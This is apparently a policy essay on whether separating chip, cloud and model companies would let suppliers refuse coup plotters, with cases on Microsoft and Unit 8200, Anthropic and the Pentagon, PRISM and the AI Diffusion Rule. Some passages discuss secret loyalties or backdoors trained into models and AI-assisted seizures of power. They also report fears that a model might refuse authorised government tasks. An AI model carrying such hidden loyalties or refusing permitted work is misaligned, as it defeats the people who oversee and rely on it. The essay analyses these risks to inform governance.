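Anthropic chose the partners, however, and it selected organisations whose software many people depend on, which is a sensible way to prevent cyberattacks. To guard against a seizure of power, the list would also need courts, legislatures, opposition parties' security teams and more than one branch of the armed forces, and someone other than the developer should choose them. They would need to be able to test the model the developer's staff currently use, because an older version may not help them much.

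Releasing the model to everyone would end exclusive access, but it would also give the model to attackers, who can move faster than defenders. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a hospital has to find its flaws, fix them and install the repairs without switching off equipment that patients depend on. Anthropic said in June that checking and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck, and it estimated that a major attack on most of its new partners' software could affect more than 100 million people.

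I think the general release of a model like Mythos Preview in February would have done considerable harm and only a little to prevent a coup. That judgement depends on timing, and it can change quickly. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with new safeguards one week later.

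Fable spreads most of the model's abilities but holds back the most dangerous ones, which are also those a plotter would most want to keep exclusive. A staged release of these abilities looks better than giving them to everyone or keeping them within the developer. Independent evaluators would get access first, then several public institutions and the people who maintain critical software, and then others once the worst flaws have been fixed. The first stage should begin when a developer's staff start relying on the model, because Anthropic's staff had already been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it.

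## Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200: a cloud company that refused a customer

In September 2025 Microsoft switched off some of the cloud and AI services it was selling to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit that does much the same work as America's National Security Agency. This is probably the best real example of the veto that structural separation is supposed to create. It is also awkward for supporters of separation, because Microsoft refused even though it owns both a cloud and AI models.

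### What the unit stored in Azure

The project began after Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, in late 2021. The unit's own servers could hold the phone calls of tens of thousands of suspects. Microsoft's engineers helped it build a separate area in the company's cloud, Azure, that could store the calls of millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. This account comes from *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian that draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

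By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Some of it may have belonged to army units other than Unit 8200. A later Guardian report, republished in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, put the recorded calls at up to 8,000 terabytes.

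Three intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the army had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. Several sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest somebody in the West Bank but lacked a good enough reason, it searched the recordings for an excuse.

### How Microsoft found out

Microsoft kept this data on its own machines for about three years and, by its own account, didn't know what the data was. Employee complaints and press reports led to a first review. In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the company's terms of service. It also said it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did in other companies' clouds. Fortune noted that Microsoft didn't name the outside firm that had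 helped with the review, or publish that firm's report.

The Guardian and its partners published their investigation on 6 August, and Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to carry out a further review. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the investigators had not opened any of the ministry's files, because Microsoft protects its customers' privacy, but had read Microsoft's own financial records, documents and emails. These supported parts of the newspaper's story, showing that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

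Many of the same business records must have existed in May, but they became useful once somebody made a specific allegation to check them against. Like the records Anthropic's cloud providers hold, they revealed little about the customer's purpose on their own.

Some people at Microsoft may have known more than headquarters did. One intelligence source said that staff at the Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed, since the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. Some of the engineers had served in Unit 8200. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel's use* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that the inquiry examined whether employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the army. Separate ownership protects less if the supplier's local staff feel loyal to the customer.

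Outsiders and junior employees did most to expose the project. Sources talked to journalists, and somebody leaked the documents. An engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at a conference in May, and in July 60 investors asked Microsoft to review how it monitors customers who misuse its AI. All Israel News' *IDF says it preempted Microsoft ban on Intelligence unit’s cloud access* reports that Microsoft fired four employees who had joined unauthorised protests on its premises. The company has since given staff a way to report misuse anonymously.

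Unit 8200 needed intelligence officers to run its system and a team of Microsoft engineers to help build it. If AI agents had done those jobs, fewer people could have talked to a newspaper, and Microsoft might still be storing the calls.

### Where the data went

Microsoft disabled only some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. It kept selling the ministry other software, translation and protection against cyberattacks.

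By then the unit seems to have removed the recordings. According to the Irish Examiner, it moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the August investigation, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them in Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented, so the destination is unconfirmed. Microsoft disabled the services 50 days after the investigation was published, which gave the unit ample time to copy its files.

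The Israeli military said that it had backed up its data and that the cut-off had done no harm. A document in an American criminal case casts some doubt on this. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (October 2026) reports that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, told the FBI that Microsoft had blocked its access to some original recordings since September 2025. The recordings are of calls by a man accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. Perhaps the backups were incomplete, or covered only Unit 8200's own files. The refusal therefore did Israel some harm, but there is no good evidence that it ended the surveillance.

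Amazon acted much faster against Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. After a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Amazon Web Services told Parler that the network had failed to remove posts encouraging violence, and cut it off on 10 January. Amazon didn't need a leak to discover the posts, because anybody could read them. Apple and Google also removed Parler's app from their stores. Parler was offline for about five weeks, until a smaller company, SkySilk, agreed to host it.

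### What a refusal needs

Microsoft needed both knowledge of the misuse and a contract that let it act. Its standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* argues that Israel made termination easy by signing an ordinary commercial contract and storing the data abroad.

Israel's main cloud contract, Project Nimbus, seems to be very different. Google and Amazon won the $1.2 billion contract in 2021. A second investigation by the same three outlets, republished by The Wire, describes leaked finance ministry documents about its terms. According to the documents, the two companies may not suspend Israel's services even if Israel breaks their terms of use, and would face heavy financial penalties if they did. Google replied that its published policies govern the contract, and Israel's finance ministry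 declined to disclose the terms. If the documents are accurate, Amazon would have had no right to refuse the recordings even if it had known exactly what they were.

The supplier must also be willing to lose the business. Microsoft had expected hundreds of millions of dollars from Unit 8200 over five years. If that meant $500 million, the unit would have brought in $100 million a year, about a hundredth of what OpenAI brought Microsoft in a single quarter. Microsoft could give up that much fairly easily, and protesters and anxious investors were also pressing it to drop the customer. So its behaviour towards Unit 8200 is weak evidence of how it would treat OpenAI.

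Finally, the customer must have no ready substitute for its supplier. Unit 8200 had several, and one source said that buying its own servers would have cost the unit much less than using Azure. Parler struggled for longer to find a replacement, though it needed only ordinary web hosting. A developer that needed a million of the best AI chips would find it harder than either of them to replace its supplier.

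### How competition weakens a veto

A simple model can illustrate the effect of substitutes, using invented numbers. Suppose that a plan needs supplies from *n* layers of the AI stack, and that each layer has *m* interchangeable suppliers, each of which refuses independently with probability *p*. A layer stops the plan only if all its suppliers refuse, which has probability *p*^*m*. The plan goes ahead only if every layer has at least one willing supplier, so the probability that somebody blocks it is

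1 − (1 − *p*^*m*)^*n*

If each supplier has a 30 per cent chance of refusing, the results are:

| Layers the plan needs | One supplier in each | Two suppliers in each | Three suppliers in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 2 | 51% | 17% | 5% |
| 3 | 66% | 25% | 8% |

Separating chips, cloud computing and models gives more companies the ability to refuse a customer, but a refusal doesn't stop a customer who can switch to a competitor in the same layer. Three layers with three suppliers each are therefore a much weaker safeguard than one layer with a single supplier.

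Thirty per cent is probably too high. If a supplier had a 10 per cent chance of noticing the plan and a 50 per cent chance of refusing once it noticed, *p* would be only 0.05. One supplier in each of the three layers would then block the plan 14 per cent of the time, and three suppliers in each layer would block it about once in 2,700 attempts. Suppliers would therefore block the plan much more often if they had better information, whoever owned them.

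Customers can also choose the suppliers least likely to refuse them. Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft to the Nimbus contract partly because they were willing to accept Israel's conditions. If one of three cloud companies has promised never to refuse a customer, the chance that all three will refuse that customer is zero, whatever the other two do.

#### Suppliers that act together

The model assumes that suppliers decide independently, but a government could pressure all of them at once. If there is an even chance that it does, and no supplier refuses under that pressure, the 66 per cent for three single suppliers falls to 33 per cent. If every supplier in every layer always made the same decision, three layers would be no better than one, and the figure would be 30 per cent.

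Suppliers can also strengthen a veto by acting together. If a newspaper report persuaded either all the cloud companies or none of them to refuse, the customer could no longer get around a refusal by switching companies. If the suppliers within each layer all made the same choice, and the layers were still independent of one another, three suppliers per layer would again block the plan 66 per cent of the time. A court order that bound every supplier would make them act together more reliably than a newspaper report would. A country could then keep competing cloud companies without giving a plotter several chances to find a willing one.

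#### Plotters who supply themselves

If a plotter already owns a trained model and all the chips the plan needs, *n* and the chance of a veto both fall to zero, unless someone can cut off the electricity.

An integrated company gets the same result for any layer it owns, since it is unlikely to refuse itself. Separation increases the chance of a veto most in this case. If such a company needed far more compute and only its former cloud division had enough to spare, selling that division would raise the chance of a veto from zero to 30 per cent. If three cloud companies had enough to spare, the sale would raise it to only 3 per cent.

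The greatest benefit would therefore come from separating a company like Google while compute was scarce, before it had all the chips a plot needed. Even then, the cloud's new owner would have to see a reason to refuse the AI company more compute. Microsoft and Amazon have turned away outside customers without being split up, so a cloud company would need to be separate only to refuse its own AI division.

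### A private veto over public decisions

The same arithmetic applies to lawful plans. If suppliers were as likely to refuse an elected government as a plotter, they would block 66 per cent of public projects that depended on three suppliers, none of which could be replaced. A private veto is worth having only if suppliers can usually tell lawful plans from plots.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security* argues that a foreign company should not have this power. Armies run maps, communications and logistics on commercial clouds, and civilians rely on phone apps for air raid warnings. A compliance team in another country could disable these services during a war, and the people under attack could not vote that team out. Microsoft did nothing this drastic, but its contracts might have allowed it to go further. In a coup, a cloud company that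 sided with the plotters could cut off the elected government and accuse it of breaking the terms of service.

In *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, Berger (2025) sees more value in private refusals. He argues that intelligence agencies under pressure to prevent the next attack can't be relied on to restrain themselves, and that courts tend to defer to governments on national security. But he doubts that technology companies are well placed to decide what to refuse. If Microsoft won't store the recordings, for instance, it would also have to decide whether to stop the unit from analysing them in Excel.

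He suggests that companies publish clear policies on what customers may do, and that American lawmakers consider giving the federal government a say in whether companies can refuse a customer. The second idea would make companies more accountable, but it would be dangerous if the president were the plotter, since he could forbid them to refuse him.

Published criteria would at least let a customer know the rules in advance. Microsoft did fairly well by this standard. It applied an existing rule, and its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026) adds that the ministry had a chance to show that it was complying. But the summary is only five pages long, and The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* notes that nobody examined the contents of the data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights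 group, has asked Google and Amazon to go further by publishing an independent assessment of Nimbus and explaining how they enforce their AI principles.

The criteria would also have to cover the right danger. A ban on mass surveillance wouldn't stop a developer from training a secret loyalty into a model. A more useful rule would forbid customers from using AI to keep someone in office in defiance of an election or a court ruling.

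Courts could review refusals afterwards. Parler sued Amazon the day after it went offline, and ten days later a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore its service. A law could let suppliers suspend a customer immediately if they justified the decision to a judge within days and kept the customer's data intact. The missing recordings in the American prosecution show why preserving data matters. Emergency services could stay online in the meantime. Such a law would protect legitimate governments better than a company's promises would, but it would fail if the plotters already controlled the courts.

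Contracts can also undermine court review. According to The Wire, the Nimbus contract requires Google and Amazon to warn Israel secretly if a foreign court orders them to hand over its data and forbids them to disclose the order. They would do so by paying Israel a sum based on the country's dialling code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). Both companies deny evading their legal obligations. A plotter with the same arrangement would learn of a secret investigation in time to hide evidence or act early.

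Court review might also persuade governments to keep using outside suppliers. The Israel Democracy Institute wants Israel to build computing capacity under its own control, or at least to demand "ironclad contractual guarantees". Berger expects other countries' security agencies to become more cautious too if companies often cut them off. Contracts like Nimbus would take away the supplier's right to refuse, and a government that ran its own data centres would not need a cloud company.

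## Anthropic and the US Department of Defense: government power over separately owned firms

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the US Department of Defense under the name Department of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The clause would require AI developers to give up the right to refuse lawful uses of their systems. Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits on what the armed forces could do with Claude. The government then tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and military contractor.

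Anthropic had no parent company and rented its compute, so it was already close to the kind of developer that structural separation would produce. Its dispute with the Pentagon tests whether such a developer can refuse a government. This may be the most important kind of refusal, because a president who wanted to stay in office illegally would start with far more power than any chief executive.

### Two limits and an ultimatum

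American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. Once it had supplied a model, it couldn't change the model, switch it off or see what the Pentagon asked it to do.

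In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions, and Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. For instance, an agency can already buy records of people's movements, but has never had enough analysts to compile them into a file on each person.

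Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since together they implied that Claude was both dangerous and essential.

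Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The following morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

| Measure | Effect | Position in late 2026 |
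|---|---|---|
| Order under the Defense Production Act | Would have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits | Threatened only |
| Trump's directive | All agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Ruled unlawful in August |
| Hegseth's announcement | Military contractors stop all business with Anthropic | Ruled unlawful in August |
| Designation under the Pentagon's own procurement law | Excludes Anthropic from national security systems | Ruled unlawful in August |
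| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law | Excludes Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | Upheld in September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

### The government's case

The government's main argument is about who commands the armed forces. Voters elect the president, who appoints the defence secretary, but they did not elect Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The law already limits what soldiers and spies may do. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, the only effect of Anthropic's limits was to give a private company the right to interpret them.

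Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over how the military lawfully uses it, because commanders then can't be sure what they will be able to do with it.

Michael gave examples of that uncertainty. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits, and that a commander under missile attack couldn't wait for an answer. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude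 had also refused some requests from the government's disease control agency.

Michael's most serious worry was that Claude was a "black box" in which a hostile developer could hide biases or backdoors. This resembles a secret loyalty, except that the model would serve the developer's moral views rather than a plotter's ambitions. The worry was reasonable, because nobody can reliably rule out either. Anthropic replied that it had no access to deployed models, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before use. That is a good answer to the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle, but a weaker one to the fear that it might train the next version to fail at certain tasks.

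### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin, in the Northern District of California, ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model, so its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin found that officials had distrusted the company mainly because it criticised them in public, and that punishing it for this violated the First Amendment. She also found that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before punishing it. She agreed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal.

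A month later, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The same judges had refused to suspend the designation in April, weighing financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict" (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

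In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's words show that it had different threats in mind. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

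The government has a strong case for buying another company's model, which Lin accepted, but a very weak one for stopping an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to write its payroll software. The difficult question lies between these, and the D.C. Circuit's answer worries me more than the result for Anthropic, because if a refusal on principle counts as evidence that a company might sabotage its product, every supplier has a reason not to disclose its principles.

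### Whether the refusal held

There is no sign that Anthropic has dropped its two limits, though refusing to do so has harmed the company considerably. The refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting a frontier model without those limits.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Sam Altman said the agreement reflected similar principles, including a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". By June the Pentagon was also testing models from Google and xAI, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the final stage of the move away from Anthropic, about seven months after the dispute became public.

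The Pentagon didn't have to go without AI during those seven months, which would otherwise have been a long delay for somebody planning a coup. Trump's directive allowed a six-month phase-out and threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it didn't help. Anthropic also couldn't have switched off the copies already running on military systems. So the third of the four conditions wasn't met, because the Pentagon could both turn to competitors and keep using what it had.

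Competition made the refusal less effective. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If Claude had been the only model good enough for the work, Hegseth would have had less leverage but a stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act.

#### Pressure through customers and suppliers

The government's threats had effects far beyond weapons. Within about a week, the Treasury, the health department, a housing finance regulator and many other agencies had begun to remove Claude. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion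 dollars of its total 2026 revenue. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers, suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

The greatest danger to Anthropic was losing access to compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors, so Hegseth's announcement, read literally, barred them from renting Anthropic any chips. Strict enforcement would have shut down most of Claude. The three companies said in early March that they would keep offering Claude for work unrelated to defence, and Lin suspended the ban on 26 March. She later found that the law gave Hegseth no power to impose it.

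Google's Gemini is much less exposed to this kind of attack because Google runs it on its own cloud, so no official can frighten a separate cloud company into dropping it. A separately owned cloud company can refuse to serve a dangerous developer, but separation also has a real disadvantage, because a government can pressure that company to drop a developer that has refused an unlawful order. The cloud company may have no stake in the developer and still depend on the state for billions of dollars in contracts.

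### How a state can direct companies it doesn't own

Restricting who may own chips, clouds and models wouldn't reduce the government's powers over them. The most direct of these is the power to issue compulsory orders. In January 2001 President Clinton used the Defense Production Act to make natural gas companies keep supplying a Californian utility that was close to bankruptcy. The gas companies had separate owners, and several would have preferred to stop selling to the utility because it might not pay. An order to Anthropic could have gone further by requiring it to retrain Claude, but it isn't clear that the Act allows that.

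Procurement is less coercive but can reach just as many companies. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum put the same clause into the Pentagon's contracts with every AI supplier. Each supplier could refuse, but knew that a competitor might accept.

Governments can also control releases. An order in June led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers. The administration later lifted the controls with restrictions attached, according to *OpenAI offers feds a stake, Anthropic gets out of AI model jail* (Hof, 2026). If the same officials approve every developer's releases, they can delay one company's model and let a more obedient company's model through.

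Government shareholdings would tie AI companies more closely to the state. Hof says OpenAI reportedly suggested giving the US government 5 per cent of its shares, possibly as the first of several government stakes in AI companies. Critics called this a bribe to an administration that also regulates OpenAI. A 5 per cent stake is far smaller than the half-ownership in the Sanders bill, but it could still give officials a reason to favour companies the government partly owned, and give those companies a reason to stay on good terms with officials.

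Nationalisation gives a government the most control over separately owned firms. In December 1917, eleven years after the Hepburn Act barred American railways from carrying most goods they produced or owned, President Wilson took control of nearly all the railways for the war. Shareholders still owned them, but the Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, ran them as a single system. The government returned them in 1920. Congress had authorised the takeover in advance. President Truman had no such authority when he seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. Legislation and the courts determined whether these takeovers stood, and the number of owners had little effect.

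### PRISM: many companies, one programme

A government can also secretly combine companies' services. In June 2013, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a program through which the agency collected emails, chats and files from nine internet services. Microsoft had joined in 2007, Yahoo in 2008, Google and Facebook in 2009 and Apple in 2012. All nine supplied the agency, although most had different owners and several were fierce competitors.

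The companies denied giving the NSA direct access to their servers and said they had only complied with legal demands. Congress had authorised PRISM, which targeted foreigners abroad, and a secret court supervised it. The programme was therefore very different from a coup, but a president with worse intentions could use the same method.

Yahoo at first refused the demands and challenged them before the secret court. It lost in 2008, after the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The public learned of the threat only in 2014. None of the companies exposed the programme, because the law required them to keep the demands secret. One person working for the government exposed it nearly six years after Microsoft joined.

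### State direction in China

Chinese AI companies compete hard and mostly have separate owners, but the state can direct all of them. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) describes both China and the United States as tightening control over frontier models in July 2026, with governments wanting a say in when developers release models and who may use them. China started earlier, and since 2023 it has required developers to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering many generative AI services to the public.

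Chinese officials can influence a company without owning much of it. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of an important subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and got the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told competing companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

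Integration offers little protection either. Alibaba owns a cloud business, designs chips and develops the Qwen models. After its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in October 2020, officials halted the share sale of its affiliate Ant Group, and the following April the competition authority fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. The main difference between China and the United States here is that a company in China can't expect a judge to overrule the country's leaders, whereas Anthropic got a court order within four weeks of Trump's directive.

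### A few large companies or many small ones

Separation might make companies too weak to resist a government. A large company can afford years of litigation and survive losing one customer. In 2016 Apple, which designs its own chips, phones and operating system, refused to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. The FBI dropped the case after it found a substitute, as the Pentagon did, in an outside company that could unlock the phone.

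Large companies also have more to lose by defying the government. Google needs the government's goodwill on cloud contracts, mergers and two antitrust cases, so officials have many ways to reward or punish it. In 2026 its models were among those the Pentagon tested as replacements for Claude, while Anthropic, a much smaller company, held out against the Pentagon's demands. Pressure from staff can still lead a large company to refuse government work. Google was already large in 2018, when it gave up a Pentagon project after thousands of employees protested against using its AI to analyse drone footage.

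This suggests that a company's willingness to refuse depends more on its leaders and employees than on how many layers it owns. Size matters more for surviving the punishment. Anthropic could probably have absorbed losing several billion dollars, but a start-up with one large federal contract could not. No developer that rents its compute could survive for long if all its suppliers dropped it.

Supporters of separation can reply that more companies mean more places where somebody might refuse or expose an unlawful order. The two effects are very different in strength. To block the order, every capable supplier has to refuse, but to expose it, one is enough. Suppose each company that receives the order has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. If the government needs seven companies, the chance that at least one of them does so is

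1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 52%

If the government needs only one company, the chance is 10 per cent. The NSA needed many companies because each held different people's messages, but a president who wants a model to plan a coup needs only one developer and can start with the one he trusts most. PRISM also suggests that the chance is below 10 per cent when the law forbids companies to speak.

Exposure worked better in Anthropic's dispute. Amodei could publish his objections because the demand wasn't secret, and he knew what the Pentagon wanted because the clause was in writing. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting him, even though their companies were competing for the work. They were free to speak partly because they didn't work for Anthropic or the Pentagon.

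Having more developers would therefore make an unlawful order somewhat more likely to leak but would do little to stop the order. Congress could do more by writing limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law, so that the Pentagon couldn't avoid them by changing suppliers. It could also forbid officials to threaten a company's other customers or its cloud providers to punish it for refusing a contract.

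### The case for a public project

Some researchers would rather governments joined AI development openly, under agreed rules, than took control of it in a crisis. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and AI companies would carry out frontier training runs together. He expected that by 2030 the largest training run might need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of power, at a cumulative cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. He thinks that if only a handful of projects could afford this, a shared one would be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology giant or a single country.

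The cost argument looks weaker than it did in 2024. By the end of 2025 OpenAI alone had more than a third of that power capacity, and several competitors were spending on a similar scale. But the legitimacy argument doesn't depend on cost, and Anthropic's dispute arguably strengthens it. A parliament or a treaty would be a better way to decide on autonomous weapons than a contract negotiation between Amodei and Michael.

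Belfield pairs the partnership with extensive safeguards:

- Developers would notify regulators of large training runs and assess the risks first, and might eventually need approval.
- Security would have to improve until it could stop even foreign governments from stealing a model.
- Auditors would check companies' reports of how they used their chips, in time by inspecting data centres.
- Independent evaluators would test models, and regulators could delay a release.
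- An international agency would monitor the national regulators, and countries outside the system could not import advanced chips.

The partnership would begin with a pilot project, and investment would grow only as the pilot showed results. The remaining frontier projects would join later. This would give the partners time to find out whether they could work together before they depended on one another.

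Most of these safeguards protect better against accidents, theft and secret training runs than against the governments that run the project. Once the other frontier projects had joined, a leader who took control of the partnership would face no serious rival among its members. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are wary of centralised projects for this reason.

Allied governments could provide the missing check if important decisions required their votes. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have suggested Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, as a model for governing advanced AI. The American member of Intelsat began with 61 per cent of the votes, but important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more, so the United States couldn't make them alone. Such votes would matter little in a joint AI project whose data centres were all in the United States, because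 a president could lock the other members out with an order like the one that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Spreading the data centres across several member countries, each with its own copy of the model, would make the allies' votes harder to ignore, but it would also give thieves more places to try to steal the model.

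## The AI Diffusion Rule: limiting shares of compute instead of separating layers

On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, his administration issued an export regulation known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have limited how much of the world's AI compute could be located in most countries. It is the closest the United States has come to an official horizontal cap, but its percentages only limited where compute could be located, so a company could have owned any share of the world's AI chips if it put enough of them in the right countries.

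### How the rule rationed compute

The rule sorted countries into three groups. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the text, lists the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, as the most favoured group. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo formed the least favoured group. All other countries, including Switzerland and India, faced quotas.

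The rule set quotas in "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. A middle-group country's quota of 790 million for 2025 to 2027 came to about 50,000 H100s. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington.

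| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| Company based in the United States or an ally, buying for use there | None |
| Small buyer in the middle group | About 1,700 H100s a year, outside the country's quota |
| Other buyers in the middle group | About 50,000 H100s per country, or 100,000 with a government agreement |
| Company with "national" trusted status | About 320,000 H100s per country by 2027 |
| Company with "universal" trusted status, based in the United States or an ally | At most 25% of its compute outside those 19 countries, and at most 7% in any one country there |
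| Company based in an embargoed country | Officials would normally refuse a licence |

An American company with universal status also had to keep at least half its compute in the United States. If it owned 1 million H100s, it could put up to 250,000 in the middle group but only 70,000 in any one country there, so it would need at least four countries to use its full allowance. If it bought another million, these limits would double. The White House wanted to spread American technology "while keeping frontier training at home", and a limit on the company's total size would not have served that purpose.

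The limit for national status came closest to capping how much compute one owner could have. But a company could apply for the status separately in each country, and each approval would let it have up to 320,000 more H100s in that country.

The rule might even have increased concentration. Universal status required round-the-clock guards or intrusion detection, yearly security audits and chip counts every six months, which the largest cloud companies could most easily afford. The rule would also have kept more of the world's compute on American soil, where a president can give orders to the people who run it.

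### Why the rule went, and what replaced it

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the main requirements. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told its staff not to enforce the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

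Formally repealing the Diffusion Rule took another 18 months. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, Congress's auditor, the GAO, found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, although BIS was acting as if it were not.

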